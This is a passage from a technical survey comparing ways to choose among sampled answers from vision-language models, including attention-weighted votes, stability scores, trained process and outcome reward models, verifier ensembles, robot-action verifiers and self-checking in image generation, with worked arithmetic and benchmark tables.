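Cho and colleagues' selection method, LookBack, adds the logarithm of this share to each token's log-probability. It then averages the results over the candidate's tokens, giving more weight to tokens with a high share. When a random image replaced the right one, LookBack lost at least 90 percent of its advantage over picking a candidate at random, so its score depends on the right image.

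A response can depend on the image and still be wrong. With 25 candidates, LookBack recovered only 13 to 15 percent of the headroom for each of three models, averaged over four benchmarks. In one failure, the question was whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby. The chosen response had high attention shares at the words for the animals, the baby and the comparison, but got the comparison wrong.

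The share of attention on the image also doesn't show which part the model attends to, and a model can attend to the right part and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used images in which people had marked the relevant region. The deeper layers of several VLMs gave that region much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the final answer was wrong.

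### Stability

A stable answer is one that the model repeats after a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer, such as a small crop, rotation or shift. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that models were far more likely to be right on questions where their answers were stable. Stability can therefore help a system decide which questions to trust a model on. Choosing among candidate answers to the same question is a different problem, because stability may mostly reflect how easy the question is.

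Wrong answers can be nearly as stable as correct ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, resized or rotated images, or printed text on them. Qwen3-VL-2B stayed correct in 48,836 of the 51,657 trials (94.5 percent) where it had answered correctly on the original image, and stayed wrong in 29,436 of the 32,126 trials (91.6 percent) where it had not.

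Some of those wrong answers changed to a different wrong answer. The overall rate of changed answers implies that about 88 percent of the wrong answers stayed the same. By the accept-or-reject formula, staying the same after one alteration multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 0.945/0.88, or about 1.07. Staying the same after many alterations would be stronger evidence, unless wrong answers that are unchanged by one alteration also tend to be unchanged by the others. Expectations can keep a wrong answer from changing. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out that a stable, unanimous answer can still be wrong when a video contradicts what usually happens.

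### Weighting a vote by quality

VisConf, a method from Usman and colleagues, multiplies a candidate's average confidence by its average image-attention share. Confidence here is self-certainty, rescaled within each question before averaging so that the 5th percentile of all token values across the candidates becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. A candidate needs a reasonable level of both confidence and attention to score well, though not necessarily at the same tokens.

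The system can return the candidate with the highest score, or it can use the scores to weight a vote. In the weighted vote, the candidate ranked r out of N gets a weight of (N − r)/(N − 1), so the best counts as one vote and the worst as zero. The system then returns the answer with the largest total weight.

Of the eight answers about the baseball players, three are "three", which is correct, and five are "four". If the correct answers rank first, second and fourth, their weights are 7/7, 6/7 and 4/7, which add up to 2.43. The other five add up to 1.57, so "three" wins. If the correct answers rank second, fourth and seventh, the totals are reversed and "four" wins. The three correct answers need an average rank of 3 or better to overturn the five-to-three vote.

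Usman and colleagues tested three small open VLMs on three benchmarks, with 8, 16 and 32 candidates per question. The table shows averages across all of these settings. Headroom recovered is calculated from an average coverage of 85.1 percent.

| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 50.80 | 0% |
| Top candidate by LookBack | 52.70 | 6% |
| Top candidate by self-certainty | 52.83 | 6% |
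| Top candidate by VisConf | 53.78 | 9% |
| Majority vote | 55.38 | 13% |
| Vote weighted by LookBack rank | 55.86 | 15% |
| Vote weighted by VisConf rank | 56.36 | 16% |

Agreement among the candidates accounts for most of the gain. A plain vote scores 4.58 points higher than a single sample, and weighting the votes by VisConf adds another 0.98. Picking the candidate with the highest VisConf, without voting, scores 1.60 points lower than the plain vote. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in text, where the best of several ways to weight votes by self-certainty beat the plain vote by only 0.4 points on average.

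The scores are barely better than chance at telling correct candidates from incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VisConf scores a correct candidate above an incorrect one from the same question 55 percent of the time. Confidence or attention alone does so 53 percent of the time. Returning the top candidate relies on this weak signal and ignores how many other candidates agree. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the candidates that give the same answer, so many small differences can decide a close vote.

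The weighting helped when the vote was close. With 32 candidates from InternVL3-8B, it corrected 110 of the plain vote's errors and introduced 53 new ones over 4,230 questions. But on the 521 questions with only one to four correct candidates, it corrected six errors and introduced one, so a correct answer that the model rarely gives is still almost never selected.

On the closely contested question about the two people on a bench, the weighted vote gave the correct answer 9.06 of the 16 available points, enough to win. On another question, about whether there were fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans, the correct answer won the plain vote 17 to 15 but lost the weighted vote.

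The improvement is small but has some practical value, because the weighted vote with 16 candidates beat the plain vote with 32 for all three models. However, reading the attention weights requires access to the model's internals, and it slowed generation by about 18 percent with 32 candidates.

### Does stability help, or do short answers?

A stability score needs new samples, which makes its benefit harder to measure. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) illustrates stability scoring with a prompt that contains the phrase "A seed grows into a tree" and an image for which the correct answer is "leaf". In eight samples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "seed" five times and "leaf" three times, so a majority vote picks the answer favored by the model's language prior over the one the image supports. If "leaf" is the answer the model keeps giving when the image is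 cropped or rotated, a stability score could select it.

Their method starts with eight chain-of-thought answers to the original image. It then makes six altered versions, using two kinds of crop, a masked background, a change of brightness or contrast, a rotation and a change of scale. The model gives four short answers, without reasoning, to each version. The score of an answer is:

votes among the eight original answers + 2 × (sum over the six versions of the share of short answers that match it)

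Suppose "leaf" makes up three quarters of the short answers to every version and "seed" makes up the rest. Then "leaf" scores 3 + 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 12 and "seed" scores 5 + 2 × 6 × 0.25 = 8, so the method returns "leaf".

On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the stability method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 86.2 percent, from 54.4 percent with a majority vote. But the vote used eight samples, all with reasoning, while the stability method used 32, 24 of them in a short format, so the gain could come from the altered images, the extra samples or the short format.

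Zheng and Kurban therefore added a control that takes a majority vote over 32 answers, the same eight plus 24 short answers to the unaltered image. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs. MATH-Vision tests mathematics with diagrams, and ViLP contains questions like the one about the seed, where language alone suggests the wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Majority vote, 8 samples | Stability, 32 samples | Control, 32 samples |
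|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

The control did slightly better on TextVQA without altering any images, so the 31.8-point gain there came from adding short answers. The gain was much smaller for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with which the vote scored 78.8 percent, the stability method 81.7 and the control 81.3. Zheng and Kurban cut off the reasoning at 256 tokens and required answers to match an annotator's, so some of Qwen's low score with reasoning may come from unfinished or differently worded answers.

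The control matches the number and format of the samples but not their weights. Each short answer counts as half a vote (2 × 1/4) in the stability score and as a full vote in the control. Zheng and Kurban also report results with the multiplier set to 4 instead of 2, which makes the weights equal. The stability method then beat the control by 1.4 points on TextVQA and 0.1 on MMMU, but lost by 1.0 on MATH-Vision and 1.7 on ViLP. Altering the images still gave no consistent advantage, so the conclusion holds.

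This is because the formula makes the stability score itself a vote, mostly among the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the same image. If the model gives the same wrong answer to the copies as to the original, that answer wins this vote too. On ViLP, where the method was meant to recover the image-based answer, the control made 834 errors over three runs and the stability method corrected 13 of them. Its overall accuracy was lower than the control's, so it must also have gotten about 38 questions wrong that the control got right.

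The score did depend on the image. When Zheng and Kurban replaced the altered versions with blank images in an earlier run, accuracy on TextVQA fell from 87.7 to 7.9 percent. But as with LookBack, a score can respond strongly to the image without separating correct candidates from incorrect ones.

### Comparing selectors fairly

A new selector and the method it is compared with should get the same number of samples, in the same format. The control shows that matching the number of model calls isn't enough, because a short answer and a chain of thought can differ greatly in accuracy. Mixing formats can also distort the selector's score. On TextVQA, choosing by self-certainty from the mixed set of 32 answers gave Qwen an accuracy of 47.1 percent, lower than voting over the eight reasoned answers alone. This may be because long, fluent reasoning has higher average confidence than a few words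 read from a sign.

The comparison should include a plain majority vote wherever answers can be matched. Cho and colleagues left it out, although many of their questions have short answers, so their results don't show whether LookBack beats majority voting. In Usman and colleagues' tests, LookBack's top candidate scored 2.7 points lower than the majority vote.

Studies should also report coverage for the same candidates. Zheng and Kurban don't, so it is unclear how many of the control's errors on ViLP a better selector could have corrected. Usman and colleagues report it and use the same candidates for every rule. Their coverage is 85.1 percent, almost 29 points higher than the weighted vote's accuracy. Most of their questions are multiple choice, though, so some of that gap comes from lucky guesses.

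## Separately trained verifiers

VisConf's weighted vote, which needs no training, recovered about 16 percent of the headroom. Training a second model solely to score answers takes more resources. Such a verifier can learn from many thousands of labelled mistakes, but it also learns any flaws in the labels. It is worth the extra resources only if it beats a majority vote.

### What a trained verifier computes

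An outcome reward model reads the image, the question and a complete answer, and returns one number. Researchers usually build one by taking a VLM, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a score, and training it on pairs of answers of which one is better. The standard loss for a pair comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

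The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the correct order a probability of 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13.

In this kind of reward model, only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same score can therefore mean different things for different questions. This doesn't matter when a system ranks eight answers to one question. But the system can't tell from the scores alone that all eight are wrong, so the reward model is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain.

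A process reward model scores every step of the chain of thought, and the system combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Some newer verifiers write out their own reasoning about a solution before they score it. This takes longer, but it lets the verifier recount the players or redo the arithmetic.

### Labelling a step by how it turns out

A process reward model needs a label for every step, and human labels are slow to collect. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) employed 13 people for three days to label 26,950 steps for a test set called VisualProcessBench. At that rate, labeling the two million steps in their training set would have taken about 2,900 person-days.

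They labelled the training set automatically instead. A model wrote four solutions to each question, and the researchers split each solution into at most 12 steps. They then cut the solution off after each step and had a model finish it 16 times. The share of continuations that reach the reference answer is the estimated value of the step:

value of a step = correct continuations / 16

VisualPRM, the verifier they trained, counts a step as correct if its value is above zero, meaning that at least one continuation succeeded.

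This label depends on both the step and the model that writes the continuations. If each of the 16 continuations succeeds with probability q, the step gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − q)^16. On a four-option question, a model that guesses after a wrong step succeeds a quarter of the time, so the wrong step has a 99 percent chance of counting as correct. On a very hard question, a model might succeed only 5 percent of the time even after a correct step, which would then have a 44 percent chance of counting as wrong.

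One published training example shows how fragile these labels are and also shows another source of noise. The task is to find the date mentioned in a scanned letter. The solution's first sentence only states a plan, and one of its 16 continuations succeeded; one fewer success would have made its label negative. A later step says that the letter mentions the date "11/20", and nine of its continuations succeeded. Yet the final answer, "11/20", has a value of zero. The letter does contain that date, so the reference answer probably gives it in another form.

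When Wang and colleagues used a stricter threshold, requiring a value above 0.25, accuracy with eight candidates fell from 41.1 to 40.0 percent. The stricter rule catches more lucky guesses, but it also rejects more correct steps on hard questions.

*VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies two thresholds to the same kind of data. It counts a step as wrong if at most 2 of the 16 continuations succeed, counts it as correct if at least 12 do, and excludes anything in between from training. Lucky guesses now almost never make the wrong step on the four-option question count as correct, and that step is excluded about 80 percent of the time. But the correct step on the very hard question now counts as wrong 96 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. The remaining labels are less random but more biased against sound reasoning that the continuing model can't complete.

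Another approach is to have a stronger model read and label the steps. Ong, Pala and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini for this in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025). On solutions that contained an error, o4-mini's labels agreed with labels from continuations only about 20 percent of the time. Verifiers trained on o4-mini's labels chose better answers than those trained on continuation labels, even when the researchers tried several thresholds for the continuation method. However, o4-mini's consistent misreadings still end up in the training data.

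Of the errors that o4-mini found, 86 percent were in steps that described the image and 14 percent were in the reasoning. Ong and colleagues tested how much the image-description errors matter with 2,000 image descriptions, half of which contained one small factual change. Verifiers trained without examples of misread images approved every description. Those trained with such examples did much better but were still far from perfect. Almost 88 percent of the errors in the training data came from RAVEN, a set of abstract-shape puzzles, so far fewer came from misread photographs.

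### The first results, in early 2025

VisualPRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scores each step of a solution by the probability it gives to the label "correct" and averages the step scores. Wang and colleagues trained the outcome reward model on nearly the same data, but with one label for each whole solution. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over seven visual reasoning benchmarks, most of them mathematical.

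| Generator and selection rule | 1 candidate | 8 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, majority vote | 32.8 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, outcome reward model | 32.8 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM | 32.8 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, majority vote | 29.5 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, outcome reward model | 29.5 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
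| MiniCPM-V2.6, VisualPRM | 29.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 40.4 |

Using VisualPRM to choose among eight candidates raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy by 8.4 points, 2.4 more than voting did. For MiniCPM-V2.6, voting gained 3.7 points and VisualPRM gained 4.3 more than that. With 128 candidates, VisualPRM's lead over voting grew slightly, to 3.1 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 4.9 for MiniCPM-V2.6. Without coverage figures, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap a better verifier could close.

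The training made a large difference. Without it, an InternVL2.5-8B prompted to score the candidates reached 33.2 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for choosing at random. The 78-billion-parameter version reached 34.2 percent. These models called most steps correct, so they gave most solutions similar scores.

How the step scores are combined also matters. Averaging them gave 41.1 percent, using the lowest step score gave 40.4, and using the highest gave only 35.9. Most solutions begin with an easy step that scores close to 1, so the highest score hardly distinguishes one solution from another.

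Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, tested whether better VLMs are better scorers by prompting seven of them to score GPT-4o's answers to questions from five benchmarks. On the two benchmarks where they compared answering with scoring, more accurate models tended to be better at scoring whole answers, but this relationship almost disappeared for step-by-step scores. GPT-4o was the best of the seven at answering but a poor scorer, which Tu and colleagues attribute to its tendency to overrate responses. It was also the only model scoring its own answers, so a bias toward its own mistakes may have contributed.

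The scorers improved accuracy when the question was mostly in the text and reduced it when the question was mostly in the image. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, choosing answers by whole-answer scores raised accuracy from 58.9 to 62.2 percent on text-heavy problems but lowered it from 51.0 to 49.0 percent on image-heavy ones. Step scores gave almost identical results. This pattern is consistent with the scorers checking text more reliably than images.

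Tu and colleagues also compiled ViLBench, a test of 600 questions that they picked by ranking questions on how far step scores outperformed whole-answer scores. This selection favours step scores, which beat whole-answer scores on the test by 1.4 points on average.

### Later verifiers against a vote

Ong and colleagues trained verifiers with 3 and 7 billion parameters on o4-mini's labels. The table shows percent accuracy for the larger one, averaged over MMMU, MathVista and two sets of visual puzzles.

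| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Verifier | Verifier's lead over the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.24 | 53.54 | 53.96 | 0.42 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.67 | 53.17 | 55.55 | 2.38 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.31 | 59.68 | 59.23 | −0.45 |

These results are for one version of the verifier, trained on the full data. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher because they match the better of two versions on each benchmark.

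The verifier improves Gemma3-27B's score by almost 8 points over a single answer, and Ong and colleagues suggest that verifiers unlock latent reasoning ability in such models. But a plain vote, which picks the most common answer without judging the reasoning, gains slightly more. The correct answer was therefore already the most common one on enough questions to account for the whole improvement.

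These verifiers were trained to score individual steps, but they worked better when they gave a whole solution one score. This beat averaging the step scores by a mean of about 2 to 3 points. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with separately trained models, so the evidence doesn't favour either design in general.

Ong and colleagues also tested VisualPRM on candidates from models whose outputs it hadn't been trained on, with mixed results. On the puzzle set PuzzleVQA, using it to choose among Gemma3-27B's candidates gave 64.8 percent accuracy, 14 points better than a single answer but 5 points worse than a vote. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B on MMMU, it lowered accuracy from 66.0 to 62.4 percent.

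VRPRM, the verifier from Chen and colleagues, writes one passage about the whole solution before scoring the individual steps. The researchers first trained it to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, keeping only the reasoning whose verdicts agreed with the confident labels. They then trained it on 40,000 solutions with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the step labels.

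On VisualProcessBench, VRPRM's F1 score was 69.2, compared with 62.2 for VisualPRM and 50 for guessing. This score combines the share of real errors the verifier finds with the share of its error reports that are right, and does the same for correct steps. Without the written reasoning, VRPRM scored 65.5, so the reasoning accounts for about half of its lead over VisualPRM. VRPRM is also slower because of the reasoning, taking 2.1 seconds per solution compared with 0.4 for VisualPRM.

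VRPRM's gains from selection are far larger than any others here. When it selected among eight candidates from InternVL2.5-8B, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 36.9 to 58.7 percent, compared with 43.0 percent when VisualPRM selected. For the generators with 26 and 38 billion parameters, VRPRM's gains were 23.4 and 23.1 points. Chen and colleagues also plot majority vote and coverage on four of the benchmarks, without giving the exact values. In these plots, majority vote soon levels off as the number of candidates grows, while VRPRM keeps improving.

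VRPRM's 7-point advantage in judging steps does not easily explain a gain more than three times as large as VisualPRM's. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic questions, accuracy rose from 35.1 to 72.9 percent. Even if coverage was 85 percent, VRPRM recovered about three quarters of the headroom. One possible reason is that VRPRM, which is based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model than the generators, solves the questions itself while it writes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's own answers to the same questions would be a useful baseline. The training prompts also included the reference answer, so the verifier could check a solution by comparing results. It cannot do this when the correct answer is unknown, which makes the size of the gain more surprising.

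Similar verifiers exist for video. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,100 pairs of long answers to questions about videos. Each pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and their lengths differ by less than 25 percent, so a scorer can't succeed just by preferring longer answers. Three people removed pairs in which an answer didn't follow from its reasoning.

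The researchers trained two verifiers from the same 8-billion-parameter model. VideoDRM returns a score for each answer and was right on 63.8 percent of the answer pairs. VideoGRM reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It was right on 59.3 percent of the pairs, using a vote over eight judgements. GPT-5.2 reached 62.9 percent by the same procedure, and the base model reached 52.4 percent without verifier training. Writing out the reasoning therefore gave no advantage here, though the two verifiers were also trained differently.

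VideoGRM's preferences also depended on the order of the answers. Even after eight judgements, the rates at which it preferred the first and second answers differed by 22 percentage points. VideoDRM avoids this because it scores each answer separately. Wei and colleagues report that both verifiers improved best-of-N selection. Accuracy on pairs can't show whether the verifiers beat a vote, because a pair doesn't show how many other candidates agree with each answer.

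### Why the pool of candidates matters

Li and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy on such benchmarks predicts success at selection. To train reward models without human preference labels, they take captions from the web, change a detail in each, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and train a scorer to prefer the original. The VLM stays fixed. The scorer averages the VLM's internal values over the tokens of an answer, then computes a weighted sum of those averages. Only the weights are learned, and a 2-billion-parameter VLM requires 2,048 of them.

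This simple design did well on standard tests. The version based on a 32-billion-parameter model judged 72.4 percent of the pairs in VL-RewardBench correctly, compared with 65.8 percent for GPT-4o.

But benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer improved the choice among 16 candidates. On MathVista and MMMU, a majority vote beat the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The results differed on a set of 500 hard questions, written and checked by a language model, about photographs. The table shows percent accuracy on those questions with candidates from two generators.

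| Selection rule | Candidates from Qwen3-VL-2B | Candidates from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained likelihood score | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Reward model based on the 2B model | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Reward model based on the 8B model | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Coverage | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The larger generator often repeated the same wrong answer. On average, 85 percent of its answers to a question were the same, and the most common answer was wrong on about a third of the questions. Voting recovered 8 percent of the headroom, while the smaller reward model recovered 54 percent. The smaller generator's mistakes varied more, and for that generator voting recovered 24 percent and the same reward model recovered 26 percent.

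Which reward model did better also depended on the generator. The one based on the 8B model, which is more accurate on VL-RewardBench, did better on the smaller generator's candidates but worse on the larger generator's. Training added little in the case where external scoring helped most. The untrained score, which ranks answers by the probability a 2B model assigns them, was only 1.6 points behind the best reward model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from scoring the answers with a model other than the generator.

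A scorer's value therefore depends on how errors are distributed in the pool. Voting is already hard to beat when errors are scattered, but when most samples repeat one error, almost any scorer will help unless it shares that error, like the VLMs that approved their own misreadings of medical images.

The errors in benchmark pairs also differ from those in real candidates. Li and colleagues planted single errors in captions written by the generator, and every scorer preferred the original caption at least 93 percent of the time. But when the same reward models chose among 16 real captions, their choices were no more truthful than the caption from greedy decoding. Real captions differ in length, emphasis and wording as well as accuracy, and those other differences affected the score much more than a single error did.

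Another experiment shows that two scorers with similar average accuracy can differ much more on one type of error. The scorers were trained on different parts of the same set of altered captions, split by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, could detect the change. Their accuracy was almost the same on a general benchmark (59.7 and 60.3 percent), but on pairs that test for invented content they scored 72.0 and 78.4 percent.

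The most useful training data came from the generator. Li and colleagues labeled its candidate captions with automatic checks and retrained the scorer on 3,462 pairs of good and bad captions. With the retrained scorer choosing captions, about 32 percent contained at least one invented object, 5.1 points fewer than with greedy decoding. The scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, however, fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. Choosing the best caption in each set of 16 would have reduced the share with invented objects to about 8 percent, so the scorer missed most of the possible improvement. One automatic check both supplied many of the training labels and measured the result, so some other kinds of error may not have improved.

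Li and colleagues therefore advise testing a reward model on candidates from the generator it will work with.

### How a larger search finds a scorer's mistakes

Adding candidates raises coverage, but it also gives a flawed scorer more chances to find something it wrongly likes. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p = 0.3. With probability e = 0.01, it is a wrong answer with some feature that the scorer badly overrates, such as a confident calculation based on a misread number. The scorer ranks these answers first, correct answers second and ordinary wrong answers last. It then selects a correct answer only if the pool has at least one correct candidate and no overrated one:

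accuracy = (1 − e)^N − (1 − p − e)^N

| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 16 | over 99% | 85% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 28% |

Accuracy peaks at 88 percent with 10 candidates, and by 128 it is lower than with a single sample. The scorer is the same throughout. It looks excellent on a typical pair of answers because it rarely overrates one, but selecting the top score from many candidates makes overrated answers common among the winners. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor predictor of best-of-N performance when N is large, since only the very top of the ranking counts.

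Real scorers needn't fail this badly, because accuracy levels off instead of collapsing if they overrate some correct answers just as much. Accuracy also has a ceiling when a system keeps sampling until a verifier approves an answer. By the accept-or-reject formula, the accuracy of approved answers depends on p and the verifier's error rates, not on the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), a text-only study of programs checked by incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so even unlimited attempts could not raise their accuracy to that of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

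The multimodal evidence that scores actually decline with more candidates is suggestive. In Wang and colleagues' study, the outcome reward model's score with InternVL2.5-8B fell from 40.4 percent with 64 candidates to 39.7 percent with 128, which left it below the vote. But with MiniCPM-V2.6 the score rose from 37.5 to 38.2 percent over the same range, and changes of 0.7 points may be chance. The InternVL results show more clearly that going from eight to 128 candidates brought no improvement, since the score was 39.7 percent with both.

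On ViLBench, all three prompted VLMs did worse when choosing from 16 candidates than from 8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped the most, from 29.0 to 26.7 percent. The two verifiers trained specifically to score steps each improved by 0.3 points.

Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer human-written captions to the generator's, assuming that human captions are more accurate, but it learned to recognise human style instead. When it chose among 16 captions from the generator, its choices contained invented objects more often than random choices did in all four tests, by up to 5 points. Training on pairs of captions that differ in a single detail avoids much of this problem, because both captions have the same author and almost the same wording.

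### Combining weak verifiers

Scorers with different weaknesses may catch errors that the others miss. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed for text-only tasks, combines the outputs of many reward models and prompted judges into a single score. It weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy, because a plain average would give a nearly useless verifier as much influence as a good one.

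The weights can differ greatly. When independent verifiers approve the same answer, their effects on the odds multiply, so the logarithms of those effects add. An approval from the lenient verifier described earlier multiplies the odds by about 1.3, while one from the strict verifier multiplies them by 9. On the logarithmic scale, the lenient verifier's approval therefore has about a ninth of the weight of the strict verifier's.

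Estimating these accuracies normally requires many labelled answers. Weaver needs only a few because verifiers that are often right also tend to agree with one another. In a simple case, three verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts, half of the answers are correct, and each verifier is equally likely to err in either direction. Let a be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, so that a is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect verifier. If their errors are independent, two verifiers agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. Suppose the three pairs agree 62, 56 and 54 percent of the time. The products of their a values are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which give individual values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 without any labelled answers. The verifiers are therefore right 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time.

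With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and verifiers of the same size or smaller, Weaver averaged 87.7 percent on reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined score.

Weaver's method works less well if the verifiers make the same mistakes, because it can count shared errors as evidence of accuracy. This is a particular concern with images, because *Hidden Clones* found that even VLMs from different families often share errors.

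### When the candidates are robot actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's next movement, such as a small shift and rotation of the gripper. Sampling the model several times gives candidate movements that are rarely identical, so a system can't just count how often each one appears. Averaging them can be worse than choosing one. If half of the samples go around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into it.

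Kwok, Agia and colleagues combined sampling with a trained verifier in *RoboMonkey* (2025). The system draws a few actions from the robot's model, fits a normal distribution to the movements, and takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open or closed. It then draws more candidates from that distribution, which takes much less compute than running the model again, and a VLM trained as a verifier picks one. Compared with the robot's model alone, the system raised success rates by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks and 9 points on familiar ones.

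The training labels come from human demonstrations. Of two candidate actions, the one closer to what the demonstrator did in the same situation counts as better. This makes labelling automatic but introduces noise. If the demonstrator picked up a cup from the left, a good approach from the right counts as worse than a clumsy one from the left.

A robot has less time to verify its choices than a system that answers questions. A robot that chooses five actions a second has 0.2 seconds for each choice, including the time to generate the candidates. VRPRM takes about 2 seconds to score one written solution. A robot therefore needs a faster verifier, or it has to choose less often or have the verifier approve a longer sequence of movements at once.

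It is also often unclear at the time whether an action was correct. A robot may grasp a bottle slightly too high, lift it without trouble, and drop it several seconds later when it tilts the bottle to pour. The image at the moment of the grasp may look the same as in a successful attempt. The continuation method could in principle estimate the value of the grasp by finishing the task 16 times from that point and counting the successes. A simulator can return to the same state each time, but a real robot can't put the bottle, its contents and its own arm back exactly as they were. Researchers also can't easily measure coverage on a real robot, since that would mean trying every candidate from the same starting point.

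Small errors also add up over a task. A robot that must get 50 actions right in a row, each with an independent 99 percent chance of success, completes the task 61 percent of the time. A verifier that halved the failure rate of each action would raise this to 78 percent. But it would have to distinguish actions that succeed 99 percent of the time from ones that succeed 99.5 percent of the time, a difference that shows up only over hundreds of attempts.

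## Image generation, where judging is often stronger than producing

A VLM that checks a count of baseball players has to count them again, so it often repeats its mistake. With a generated image, producing and checking are different tasks. To draw four cups on a table, a model has to produce every pixel, including the shadows and the table between the cups. To check the picture, it only has to count the cups and compare the result with the prompt, which already gives the correct number.

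A unified model, which both interprets and generates images, may detect that its picture shows three cups instead of the requested four, even if it can't reliably draw four. Interpreting and generating images also use partly separate components. Janus-Pro, for example, encodes images differently for the two tasks, and BAGEL has a separate set of weights for each. An error in generation needn't come with a matching error in interpretation, so the model's check of its own image is more likely to add information.

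Suppose a prompt specifies four properties and a model draws each one correctly 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, 41 percent of its pictures are fully correct. Suppose the model also judges whether each property is correct, is right 80 percent of the time, and approves a picture only if it judges all four correct. It then approves 41 percent of the correct pictures but only 10 percent of those with one error, and even fewer of those with more. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is correct by at least 4, even though the model is no more accurate at judging each property than at drawing it.

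### When a model rejects its own picture

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, measured how often six unified models reject their own pictures. Each model drew a picture from a prompt and then judged whether the picture matched it. The share of rejected pictures is the non-unification score. With p for the share of correct pictures, and t and f for the acceptance rates of correct and wrong ones, as before:

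non-unification score = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

This score mixes the quality of the drawing with the strictness of the judge. If half of the pictures are correct, a judge that accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones gives a score of 45 percent. A judge that rejects 45 percent of pictures at random gives the same score, and one that approves everything gives zero. On one set of complex prompts, pictures by Show-o and Janus-Pro got similar benchmark scores (35.2 and 37.7), but Janus-Pro rejected 10 percent of its pictures and Show-o rejected none, so Show-o's perfect consistency probably reflects a lenient judge.

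Prompt difficulty also distorts the score. Most models can both draw and recognise a cat, so easy prompts may hide a gap between the two abilities. Prompts for mirror reflections, which are very hard to draw, may exaggerate it. The researchers therefore sorted nine tasks into three levels of difficulty. Easy prompts named one or two objects, medium ones added textures or positions, and hard ones required scientific knowledge that the prompt didn't state, such as what happens to an ice block at 60 degrees Celsius. Scores tended to rise with difficulty, and VILA-U's score reached 58 percent.

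To find out whether the pictures or the models' judgments of them were wrong, the researchers had a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judge the rejected pictures. At each level, it agreed with more than half of every model's rejections, and in some cases with all of them. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from weak generation. But agreement above 50 percent is weak evidence, because if 70 percent of a model's pictures are wrong, Qwen should agree with about 70 percent of rejections made at random. The check also leaves out the wrong pictures that a model approved.

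On the biology prompts, Qwen agreed with almost none of the rejections by Janus-Pro and VILA-U, so those two models probably misjudged the images. One of these prompts asks for a sweetgum tree in winter, and a judge has to know what that looks like. Qwen may not judge such cases well either. Its results differed from human reviewers' by about 1 percentage point on easy tasks, 8 on medium ones and 20 on hard ones.

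### Answering in words or in a picture

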